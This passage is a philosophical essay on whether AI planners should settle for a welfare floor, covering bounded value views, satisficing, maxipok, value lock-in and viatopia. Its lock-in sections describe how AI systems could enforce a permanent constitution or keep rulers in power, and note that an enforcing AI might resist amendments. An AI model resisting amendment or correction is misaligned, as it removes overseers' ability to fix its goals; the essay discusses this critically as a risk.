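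This depends on whose welfare W includes. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, W includes the welfare of any aliens. Suppose they have 100 million billion units in total. V is then already very close to 1, and the curve is nearly straight over the small range humans can affect, so Modest adds only 0.6% as much value as Vast, as it does on a linear view.

Forethought concludes that views with a ceiling for the whole universe are linear in practice, and so fussy. That holds for the curve above, but not for V = 1 − e^(−W/500). With this second curve, Modest adds 63% as much as Vast however many aliens there are, because the aliens' welfare shrinks both additions by the same proportion. A curve looks straight only if humanity's contribution is small compared with the range over which the curve bends, and here that range stays at about 500 billion units however large the universe is.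 Someone who adopts this curve has to explain why the range should be so short.

### Counting the bad with the good

The remaining bounded views put the ceiling on humanity's own contribution. Forethought divides them according to how they treat goods, such as happy lives, and bads, such as lives of suffering. Write *g* for the total of the goods, *b* for the total of the bads and *f* for the bounded function. The view can count them separately,

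V = *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*),

or jointly,

V = *f*(*g* − *b*).

Suppose Vast also contained 10 billion people at −50, about 1% of its population. Their combined suffering is as bad as the lives in Modest are good, so *b* is 500 billion. If bads count as heavily as equal goods, separate counting with the first curve above gives 0.994 − 0.5 = 0.494, slightly less than half the value of the original Vast. Joint counting subtracts 500 billion from about 80,000 billion before applying the curve, so V barely changes.

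The table shows the value of three futures as a percentage of the value of Vast.

| View | Modest | Crowded | Vast plus 10 billion people at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6% | 15% | 99.4% |
| Bounded for the whole universe (first curve) | 0.6% | 15% | 99.4% |
| Bounded for humanity, counted separately | 50.3% | 96.6% | 49.7% |
| Bounded for humanity, counted jointly | 50.3% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% |

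Forethought's own example is more extreme. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars. If a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then with separate counting an equally bad society around one star is enough to get halfway to the limit on badness. A civilisation with one such society would fail to be mostly great, even if it used every other star well. Separate counting therefore makes it easy to achieve enough good for a great future, but it requires people to eliminate almost everything bad.

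In Forethought's classification, mostly great futures are a broad target only on views that count goods and bads together and set a low ceiling on humanity's contribution. Forethought finds several faults with such views.

Small changes in a population can greatly change a future's value. Suppose Vast also contained 1,600 billion people at −50. Its net total would be only 5 billion units, and its value would be close to 0. Adding the 10 billion people in Modest, who would make up fewer than 1 in 250 of the population, would raise the net total to 505 billion. The future would then be slightly more than half as good as Vast, although most of the people in it would be in torment. It is very hard to believe that this future is mostly great.

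The view may also favour extinction. It limits how good the future can be, but it seems implausible that there is a limit on how bad it can be. Suppose vast numbers of people in a society suffer terribly, and a technology would either end the society painlessly or make it ten times as large. If badness were already near its limit, even a small chance of ending the society would justify using the technology. That seems wrong, since the most likely result is that ten times as many people would suffer. But if badness has no limit and one happy star system gets close to the ceiling on goodness, then using all 10²² star systems for suffering would be roughly 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make human survival bad on average.

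The third fault concerns risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether aliens contribute 0 or 10 units to the universe. Under plan A, humanity contributes 4 units either way, so the universe ends up with 4 or 14. Under plan B, humanity contributes 15 if the aliens contribute 0 and −5 if they contribute 10, so the universe ends up with 15 or 5. Plan B is better for the universe because its equally likely outcomes, 5 and 15, are better than plan A's 4 and 14. But someone who puts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution may prefer the certain 4 units of plan A. This fault matters less to AI planners than the other two because they have no reason to think their success depends on how distant aliens are doing.

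These faults are serious for a complete theory of value, but a floor doesn't depend on the view being right. In the table, the same curve that makes Modest mostly great puts Crowded at 96.6% of Vast, although nobody in Crowded has enough. So someone who wants a standard for how people live has little reason to defend easygoing views of total welfare.

### How far the argument depends on its measure

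All these percentages measure value by gambles, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. People who would choose Modest over a coin toss between Vast and Extinction seem to consider Modest mostly great. Forethought accepts that fussiness isn't intuitively obvious on this measure, but argues that no plausible general theory fits the easygoing answer.

But the refusal can have other explanations. A person might think Vast is far better than Modest but that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, or might give extra weight to the deaths of people now alive. Neither judgment implies that the two futures are close in value. So the refusal is weak evidence for an easygoing view, but it can still be a good reason to choose Modest.

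The measure also leaves some views out. A value between 0 and 1 exists only if the view can rank every pair of gambles and if, for each future in between, some gamble on the best future is exactly as good. The rule that needed a margin before ranking populations of different sizes fails the first condition, since it couldn't compare Modest with Crowded. Absolute priority for people below the threshold fails the second. The argument for fussiness therefore doesn't cover these two views, which supporters of a floor might hold, though both have the problems described in earlier sections.

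Giving extra weight to the badly off doesn't make the weaker threshold views easygoing. Under the rule that subtracts the squared shortfalls from total welfare, with *w* at 1, Modest is still worth only 0.6% as much as Vast, because the rule adds up welfare across lives just as total utilitarianism does.

We could also score a future by the share of its people who have enough, setting Extinction at 0. Modest scores 1, Vast 0.999 and Crowded 0. This view is bounded and easygoing, and it avoids the tipping problem because it uses a proportion. But a village of 100 people who all have enough would score as high as Modest, so the score works better as a standard for how people live than as a full account of value.

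Planners who are unsure which view is correct have to combine them. Forethought gives an example with two plans. The safety plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table shows each plan's expected value under three views, with a near-best future worth 1.

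| View | Safety plan | Upside plan |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Upper and lower bounds | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper bound only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If the planners give each view equal weight and average these numbers, the safety plan gets 0.53 and the upside plan gets about −333, far worse than extinction. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, that discovery should have reduced the unbounded view's influence on choices about the Earth to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. If the planners instead scale the views to have equal variance, the two plans score almost the same. A third method, based on choices where pairs of views agree, strongly favours the upside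 plan.

Forethought doesn't settle on a method, and planners shouldn't pretend to have one. The argument gives them good reason to believe that a floor may leave most value unachieved, but much less reason to risk falling below the floor to pursue that value.

### Do good societies drift towards the best?

A floor would give up much less if a society that met it went on to reach something near the best. Bostrom's defence of maxipok relies on a similar idea. The underlying claim, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy, is that likely futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, and no action can move the future outside them. If so, a society that could achieve 1% of the possible value might be almost sure to end up with 90%.

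To show what depends on this, the essay splits the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Counting a catastrophe as worth 0, an action that changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ adds

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

We can increase expected value by making catastrophe less likely or by making the other futures better. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe, *P*, is 80%, and the average value of futures without a catastrophe, *K*, is 10% of the best future's value. Raising *P* by five percentage points adds 0.5% of the best future's value, while raising *K* from 10% to 12% adds 1.6%, over three times as much. If *K* were already 90%, raising *P* by five points would add 4.5%, while raising *K* by two points would still add 1.6%. Maxipok is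 therefore a better guide if surviving societies tend to become excellent.

There is an economic argument that people would use most of their wealth to do good if they became rich enough. People's appetite for things that benefit themselves fades as they get richer, while their wish to do good may not. Someone with a galaxy's worth of wealth has little left to buy for themselves, so even a weak moral motive could decide how they use nearly all of it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible. Others have no limit when many people share them, such as wanting to be the richest person alive. People may also spend their fortunes on what they wrongly believe is right, such as filling space with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

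Convergence is more plausible among people who want to do whatever is right than among people attached to a particular cause. Two people who want to do what is right might come to hold similar views about what that is if they share all their evidence and arguments. But if one person simply wants to help cows and another simply wants to help chickens, no amount of evidence will give them the same goal. It is unclear how many powerful people will want to do whatever is right.

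The essay's two general objections are stronger. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If half go to people who use them best and half to people who waste them, the future has about half its possible value, which puts it between the two clusters. Any other split is possible too, and people could influence the split before settlement begins. A defender might reply that with thousands of independent groups, the good and bad uses would average out, so most futures would have similar value and survival would again be the main question. But that average could be well below the best, and changing the ideas that all the groups started from could raise it.

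The other objection is that someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or a continuous spread should expect a mixture, which has futures in the middle. The clusters would still dominate if much more were at stake when they existed, for example because the best use of resources was a thousand times better than the rest. But by that reasoning, views on which it was 100,000 or ten billion times better would matter even more, and the most extreme view would end up deciding everything.

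This seems enough to reject Dichotomy as a precise claim about all likely futures. It doesn't settle whether people should follow maxipok, which is a rule of thumb rather than a factual claim. A defender of maxipok could rely on a weaker version of Dichotomy, that most ways of permanently losing value would destroy over 90% of it. Those losses would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it.

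To show that another rule is better than maxipok, its supporters need to show that people can follow it. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on any event in which the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This includes the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space as well as extinction. Their rule would direct attention to real losses that maxipok ignores, but few people could say confidently whether a given decision would change the value of the future by 0.1% or 0.01%, or even whether it would raise or lower it. For now, the case against maxipok is a stronger reason to add other aims than to drop maxipok.

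### When it makes sense to stop searching

If a floor may leave most value unachieved and societies may not move towards the best outcome on their own, planners need another reason to stop at a sufficient one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. They set a level that would satisfy them and take the first option that meets it, adjusting the level if good options prove easy or hard to find.

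Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and waiting for the next one costs 2. If the best offer so far is *t*, the next one will improve on it by an average of (100 − *t*)²/200. That equals the cost of waiting when *t* is 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of 80 or more. A seller who does this gives up nothing worth having, because waiting for a better offer would on average cost more than it would gain. Real sellers don't know the range of offers, and Simon argued that people usually lack the information and time to work out the ideal level.

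AI planners are in this position because people may die of curable diseases, or rivals may act, while they look for a better plan. If they have found a plan that makes Modest very likely, and another year of research would probably improve it only slightly, they have good reason to stop looking. That reason disappears if someone offers them a better plan that is equally safe and needs no extra time or resources. It is also much weaker if the choice is permanent, because planners who settle too early might lose most of the future, while a seller who accepts too little loses money on one house.

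### Choosing less when more is available

In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that doing good enough can be morally permissible even when a person knows they could do better. In one of his examples, a hotel manager gives a stranded family the first suitable cabin on the list without checking for a nicer one. Most people would say the manager has done nothing wrong. But checking the list would take some effort, so the example doesn't show that it would be permissible to knowingly choose the worse of two cabins when the better one took no extra effort to provide.

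Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing views of this kind allow people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose Vast is about to happen, the planners' bar is Modest, and a button would turn Vast into Modest. Nobody would gain from pressing the button, and leaving it alone would require no sacrifice. If any outcome as good as Modest is good enough, the planners may press it. That can't be right, and moving the bar doesn't help, since they could still destroy any value above the new bar.

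Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, traces the fault to a mismatch between how good an outcome is and how hard it is to achieve. People adopt satisficing because always doing the best can demand too much of them. But a low bar excuses people from easy acts that would do enormous good, while a high one requires exhausting efforts for tiny improvements. A bar on outcomes alone can't fix this because it ignores effort.

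Richard Yetter Chappell instead puts the limit on the burden. On his view, a person may choose an option only if every better alternative is both more burdensome than that option and excessively burdensome. This rules out pressing the button, since leaving Vast alone is better and no more burdensome, but it lets people refuse ruinous sacrifices.

The fixed limit on the effort morality can demand also causes problems. In a case based on an objection by Joe Slater, a runaway trolley is about to kill a group of people, and the only person who can stop it must lose a leg to escape a trap. On Chappell's view, morality can't demand that much, so the person may do nothing. If they do escape, they can stop the trolley by pushing either a man or a sandbag into its path, but the sandbag is slightly further away and so a little more painful to reach. Because the whole effort is already above the limit,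 the view allows them to push the man. Weber adds a case below the limit, in which someone could take a spare bouquet to an elderly neighbour in bad weather. Blaming them for staying in their chair seems too strict.

Weber's solution is to compare the extra good with the extra burden. For a better but more burdensome option *a* and an easier option *b*, the ratio is

(goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*)/(burden of *a* − burden of *b*).

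People may choose the easier option only if every better alternative is more burdensome and has too low a ratio. Delivering the bouquet is optional because its ratio is low, while choosing the sandbag is required because its ratio is very high. There is no absolute limit on how much a person can be required to sacrifice. In another of Weber's cases, someone trapped on a railway line must not blow up a full train, even though they will die otherwise.

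A constant ratio might seem to demand too much in the long run. If a donor must give €50 to save one life, they must also give the next €50 to save another, and so on until they have nothing left. The philosopher Ulla Wessels suggests raising the required ratio as a person's burdens grow. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because each €50 hurts more as the donor gets poorer, so the ratio falls anyway. This limits how much the donor must give, but if saving a life costs little enough, they may still have to give up nearly everything.

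Suppose planners can move from Modest to Vast if each of the 8 billion people now alive gives up 5 units of welfare, a total loss of 40 billion. After subtracting that loss, total welfare rises by about 79,465 billion units, a ratio of nearly 2,000 units gained for every unit given up. A planner who accepted this measure could refuse only by requiring an extremely high ratio. If the same sacrifice instead raised everyone in Modest from 50 to 55, the net gain would be 10 billion units and the ratio only 0.25, so stopping could be permissible. Weber doesn't say what the required ratio should be, and the result also depends on whether extra lives count as a benefit.

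A government also differs from a donor. Weber's rule concerns what we can blame people for when they make the sacrifice themselves, but most of the burdens of an AI policy fall on people who didn't choose it. A government therefore can't reject a better policy merely because it is hard work for officials, but it does need to justify what it takes from its citizens. A threshold can help by limiting how badly off planners may make existing people for the sake of the future, though the train case suggests that even this limit may have exceptions when enough lives are at stake.

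### Which roles for a floor survive

Bradley's objection applies directly to planners who treat a floor as a stopping point and have no reason to do more once everyone has enough. They could turn Vast into Modest, or ignore an improvement to Modest that required no sacrifice. A limited version of the view survives, in which planners stop only when doing more would require too much sacrifice or when searching for something better is no longer worthwhile. But those burdens, rather than the threshold alone, would then justify stopping, so planners would have to reconsider whenever the burdens fell, as would probably happen with better AI.

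Treating a floor as a constraint avoids the objection, because planners must still choose the best plan among those that meet the floor, so they can't press the button. Meeting the constraint can mean giving up a lot of value, though, and someone certain of a linear view may find it hard to accept that it rules out the earlier ambitious plan. But the case for the constraint is about what people may do to one another, and it doesn't require Modest to be anywhere near as good as Vast. Weber also allows a threshold for what each person has a basic moral claim to, which is close to what this kind of floor protects.

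A floor can also serve as a first priority, provided the priority is finite and planners know when to move on. The two-part formula gives a rough guide. Suppose planners have raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 95%, and the futures that avoid it are worth, on average, 10% as much as the best future. Raising that chance to 96% would add 0.1% of the best future's value, while raising the average from 10% to 11% would add 0.95%. If the two improvements take about the same effort, planners should work next on making those futures better. Planners who worked only on safety until the risk reached zero would never move on to improving those futures, because the risk would never reach zero.

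## Securing the floor without fixing values for good

Once everyone has enough, a society has to keep it that way. Advanced AI could let a government make the necessary protections impossible to change. This might be the surest method, but it would also preserve any mistakes in those protections and could rule out futures far better than the one the government wanted to protect.

### Constitutions that AI enforces

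In the past, political arrangements changed partly because the people who upheld them died and their successors wanted something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would remove this obstacle to permanence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, summarises how. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could:

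1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI authority over the police and the military, whose own AI systems and robots would also obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident could destroy them all.
4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check that the AIs now in charge still have the same goals.

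The last step would be like letting the US Supreme Court ask James Madison what he meant.

Accurate storage is the easy part. In ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 bits in every 100 billion flip each day. Suppose the government keeps five copies of each bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. An error then survives only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. For a million gigabytes of data, the chance of even one error surviving in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. Keeping the whole archive at five separate sites would protect it from earthquakes and staff mistakes. Five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the storage, which is a lot for everything a civilisation records but trivial for the minds of a few decision-makers.

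It may be harder to keep an AI's goals stable while it learns. People's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences shift them. If AI systems are similar, a government could compare them with backups of the originals and keep them away from questions on which they behave unpredictably. But a government that kept its AIs away from moral philosophy would also lose its best chance of finding flaws in their reasoning. An AI that wanted to create as much happiness as possible might be persuaded by a bad argument to create a new kind of mind that felt nothing, and comparing the AI with its backup would not reveal the mistake if the backup found the argument convincing too.

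The plan also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they choose. If they can't but build very capable AI anyway, the AI's own values may be the ones that last.

A single country could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems closely enough to verify their goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country could make an irrevocable commitment by itself, for example to retaliate against an attack even if that would hurt its own people.

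### Rulers who don't die and citizens who never object

AI could also keep the same people in charge. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which Stalin copies his mind, or trains an AI to imitate him closely, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, that regime might never end. Medical progress could have a similar effect if it allowed rulers to live indefinitely.

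Citizens could become just as unlikely to bring about change. Most new minds after the arrival of very capable AI will probably be digital, and their designers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on a population that was certain to be loyal. Even a democracy could lose a source of moral progress if parents and developers gave every new mind today's values, because moral views may improve partly through new generations who haven't absorbed all the old ones. Adults might also edit their own minds. Religious zealots could make themselves incapable of doubt, and more moderate people might come under pressure to prove their loyalty in the same way.

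This is why *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the first laws on digital beings among the decisions that could last indefinitely. If the law lets companies build digital workers who never want rights, those workers will never campaign for them. If it instead gives every copy of a digital mind a vote, a million digital citizens doubling every month would outnumber 10 billion humans in 14 months, and could then block any change to the voting rules.

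### Early claims on space

Space could make an early advantage permanent even without a law that AI enforces. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. Targets are hard to hit from light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever claims a star system first might keep it for as long as they like. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

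Space settlement could begin soon after an explosion in AI capability. Forethought's essay estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Resources within the solar system might matter sooner. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that seized the unclaimed ones could have around a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun. It could then outgrow every rival without fighting. Access to space is already very uneven. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket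 is in regular use, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but refrain from using it.

The claim about star systems is the most speculative of these. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways round them, and nobody knows what weapons an advanced civilisation could build. The argument about the solar system rests on a much weaker assumption, which is only that one group gets there well before the others.

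### How durable would any of this be?

Nobody has built an institution of this kind, so the evidence is mainly historical examples and arguments about what is possible. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. In his essay with Assadi, he calls lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgments that neither essay derives from data.

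People in power have often tried to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But such efforts have sometimes been fragile. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

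The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would change this as much as MacAskill expects. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it "consistently rots". A group with stable values would also have to take over the world to impose them everywhere, and Hanson doubts that any AI will improve suddenly enough for its owner to do that. He adds that even a permanent world ruler would probably meet powerful aliens in about a billion years.

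Stored originals solve part of this problem because they can be brought back to correct their successors, while a firm's founders can't. They don't help when a situation arises that a constitution's drafters never imagined, such as a dispute over whether two merged minds have one vote or two. The constitution's text might then stay the same while its effects drifted.

A takeover could also be gradual. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", which leaders reach if they can use each period in power to secure a longer one. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. Leaders could therefore pass the point of no return well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

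Extinction differs less from other events than some people think when they accept that it lasts but expect the effects of everything else to fade. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space at around 50%. So preventing human extinction may mostly determine who lives here, and someone who considers that important has little reason to dismiss other lasting changes in who holds power.

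For most decisions, planners don't need to know whether an arrangement could last a billion years, because a bad one that lasted 300 years would already determine how roughly ten generations lived.

### When a guarantee costs too much

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's benefit into two parts. Existential impact comes from changing *P*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and trajectory impact comes from changing *K*, the average value of the future if people avoid catastrophe.

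The world government described at the start shows how the two can conflict. It cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, so *P* rises from 0.99 to 1. It also makes every surviving future 5% worse, so *K* falls from 1 to 0.95.

Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01

Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The net loss is 4% of the future's value. Forming the government would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

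The government still passes under both maxipok and a bare floor. If everyone who survives will have enough either way, the government raises the chance of an acceptable outcome from 99% to 100%. If the future would otherwise be Modest and the loss falls equally on everyone, each person drops from 50 to 47.5, still far above the threshold of 20. Even a government that left everyone at 20.5, a loss of 59%, would pass under the floor. A floor that also required people to have some political power might rule out the government, depending on how much control the government took from them.

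A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the essay, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might be safer, or pressing on might be safer if it lets careful developers solve the technical problems before reckless ones build something dangerous. This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since some precautions are clearly sensible. But it is a good reason to be wary of permanent measures, because a government might give up 5% of all future value without reducing the risk at all.

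### Entrench or stay open?

Suppose a society has reached the floor, the best achievable future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If people entrench the floor, they get a future worth *f* for certain. If they stay open to change, they reach the best future with probability *q*, lose everything with probability *r*, and otherwise get a future worth *f* anyway. The expected value of staying open is

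*q* + (1 − *q* − *r*)*f*,

which is higher than *f* when

*q*(1 − *f*) > *r* × *f*.

The left side is the expected gain from moving up to the best future, and the right side is the expected loss from ruin. If *q* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.2, the two sides are equal when *f* is a third.

Planners could also entrench only a few protections. Suppose this cuts the chance of ruin from 0.2 to 0.05, but also lowers the chance of the best future from 0.1 to 0.08, because some of the protections turn out to block it. The table shows the expected value of each policy.

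| Value of the floor, *f* | Entrench everything | Stay fully open | Entrench a few protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.167 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.689 |

Entrenching everything is better than staying open only when the floor is worth a lot. Partial entrenchment is the best option when *f* is between about 0.12 and 0.62, and it comes close to the best in the other two rows. The numbers are invented, and real protections might block more improvement or prevent less ruin. But the example shows why planners should ask how much ruin each protection prevents and how much improvement it blocks, rather than deciding whether to entrench the floor as a whole.

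A planner who only maximises the chance of meeting the floor ignores both *f* and *q*. Entrenching everything is certain to meet the floor, while staying open meets it with probability 1 − *r*. This planner therefore entrenches whenever *r* is above zero, even if *r* is one in a billion and the best future is almost certain.

The value of *f* depends on moral views that planners are unlikely to agree on. If Vast is the best future and value is total welfare, Modest is worth about 0.006, and with *q* at 0.1, staying open beats full entrenchment however likely ruin is. If value is average welfare instead, Modest is worth about 0.63, and with the same *q*, staying open is better only if the chance of ruin is below 6%. The earlier requirement of at least a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome would settle the choice without agreement on *f*. Partial entrenchment meets that requirement with a 95%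 chance of an acceptable outcome, while staying fully open falls short at 80%.

The model leaves out futures worse than extinction. If ruin meant a future worth −1, staying fully open would have an expected value of −0.03 when *f* is 0.1, and entrenching everything would be better. The model also treats the choice as final. Full entrenchment is permanent, but people who stay open can usually entrench something later, so the model makes full entrenchment look somewhat better than it is.

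### Treating the floor as a stage

Society could aim for viatopia rather than a final goal. Forethought describes viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can judge whether a society is in a good position to improve before they know what the best society would be like, just as people lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where to go.

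Viatopia differs from the approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks that approach has much in its favour but offers too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Besides wealth and safety, his provisional list for viatopia includes:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- helping people to reflect on their values, and making them want to
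- organising public debate so that better arguments win over time
- making decisions in ways that help people get what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this

None of these is a welfare threshold, so a society could meet the floor without being a viatopia, or be a viatopia without meeting the floor. If a regime had permanently banned any change to Modest, everyone would have enough but society could not improve. Crowded might count as a viatopia if its 1,000 billion people were steadily working out how to reach something near the best, although none of them would have enough in the meantime. Planners who care about both should require that everyone has a decent life now and that society can still become much better.

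The long reflection, an idea MacAskill has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord, is one version of viatopia. People would first make the world safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time debating what makes a good life and a good society. MacAskill has suggested that this debate could reasonably take many centuries, and that people should finish it before they fix any values or spread to other stars.

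A reflection that long would need a very low risk of catastrophe. A 1% chance per century would add up to almost 10% over ten centuries, while a 0.1% chance would add up to about 1%. Someone would also have to stop impatient groups from leaving to claim other star systems. MacAskill also proposes protecting free speech, encouraging political experiments, and perhaps setting international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous. He recognises that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

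### Who would run it, and would anyone agree?

Hanson thinks this paradox is more dangerous than MacAskill allows, because any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries could also impose its own values on all of them. He suspects that many people favor regulating such competition because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, so a world that gave up competition for debate might gain little.

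This objection is powerful against a reflection under one central authority, but weaker against a world in which several powers keep one another in check and have agreed only on a short list of things nobody may do. That arrangement would prevent catastrophe less reliably, though, and would need a way to deal with any power that broke the agreement.

Public support is another difficulty. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) considers how AI companies, governments and the public might come to accept such a plan. Arel sees an advantage in the fact that most people are satisficers, because advanced AI could easily keep them satisfied while society gradually became wiser. But satisfied people may see no reason to go on reflecting, in which case society would stay at the floor without anyone having entrenched it. Arel is also encouraged that the heads of several AI companies have signed principles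 on sharing the benefits of AI widely. Their signatures are weak evidence, as Arel partly concedes, because the same companies are under heavy commercial pressure. A country that slowed down alone might also fall behind the others.

Readers of Forethought's essay on viatopia were more sceptical. One objected to its talk of what "we" should do, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have that discussion and that even the more thoughtful ones can't agree on anything important. Another asked how AI companies and the people affected by their products would agree on a plan before someone made an irreversible change.

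These readers are probably right that humanity won't agree on a plan for its whole future, but it may not have to. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. He leaves open how widely power should be spread and whether AI systems or future generations should have a share.

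The comparison also shows that a process can exclude people from the start and then make their exclusion hard to undo. The delegates to the Convention were all white men, and the Constitution they wrote protected the slave trade from any amendment until 1808.

Another of Forethought's readers suggested a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never treats any answer about how to live as final. Arel describes researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's related idea that people reflect carefully before each major decision instead of trying to settle everything in one long debate. This seems easier to achieve than a long reflection, since it doesn't require the world to wait for centuries. But some decisions, such as who owns a distant star system, may be irreversible whenever people make them.

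### What to fix, and for how long

Under the model, the protections most worth making permanent are those that prevent the most harm and block the least improvement. Bans on killing, slavery and torture are good candidates, as is a guarantee that nobody falls far below the threshold. Few plausible accounts of the best future require killing, slavery, torture or leaving people far below the threshold, so permanent protections against them would rarely block improvement.

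Even simple protections can become inadequate or unworkable over time. A rule that protected only humans would leave out digital minds that could suffer. But if the rule covered every digital mind, someone could create a trillion of them and leave society with more than it could support. People could reduce both problems by making it easier to extend protection than to withdraw it, and by requiring anyone who creates a mind to provide for it. The exact threshold should stay open to revision, because a decent life in a very rich society may require more than it does today.

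People also need a lasting right to change everything else. Otherwise, the first government to win power could abolish free speech and elections and keep the rest of the constitution intact. If AI systems enforce the law, this right has to include the power to replace them and amend their instructions. An AI whose only goal was to enforce the original constitution might resist amendments to it, so its designers would have to make following the amendment process part of its goal from the start.

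Expiry dates suit emergency powers better than basic protections. MacAskill and Assadi recommend clauses that would require governments to reauthorise major treaties, especially those on digital rights and space. If a protection lapses unless a vote renews it every 20 years, and each vote has a 95% chance of passing, the protection has about a 60% chance of surviving 200 years and an 8% chance of surviving 1,000. This tendency to lapse is desirable for an emergency power to monitor everyone's computers. So emergency powers should lapse unless people renew them, and basic protections should continue unless people change them by a demanding procedure.

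MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. Temporary leases might be easier to agree on, since they would allow useful work in the solar system without giving anyone permanent ownership. Either rule would need the cooperation of whoever controls most of the rockets.

Waiting isn't always best, because some deals benefit both sides only while the future is uncertain, as Moorhouse (2026) argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards the insurer has no reason to offer one. Similarly, two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI might both welcome a promise that the winner will provide for the loser's citizens, but once one of them has won, it may refuse. Such a promise has to be binding to be worth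 anything, so it is reasonable to fix it early. The safest version would guarantee only a share of resources and leave each country free to decide how to live.

### Noticing when a floor has become a ceiling

Forethought warns that the world might commit itself only to some minimal moral norms that then lead to a much wider lock-in. This could happen gradually, with each new restriction looking like a reasonable way to protect the last one. For example, a government might restrict certain research to keep society safe from dangerous weapons, then monitor researchers, then restrict criticism of the monitoring. People could track this expansion by publishing a list of everything the enforcing AI forbids and having an independent body explain each addition.

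Another check is to compare welfare with resources. If a society's output grew tenfold while most people's welfare stayed at 21, its institutions would probably be treating the threshold as a target. A lack of proposals for change is harder to interpret, because people may be content or may have given up. It would be more informative to check whether critics can organise and whether communities are allowed to try different rules.

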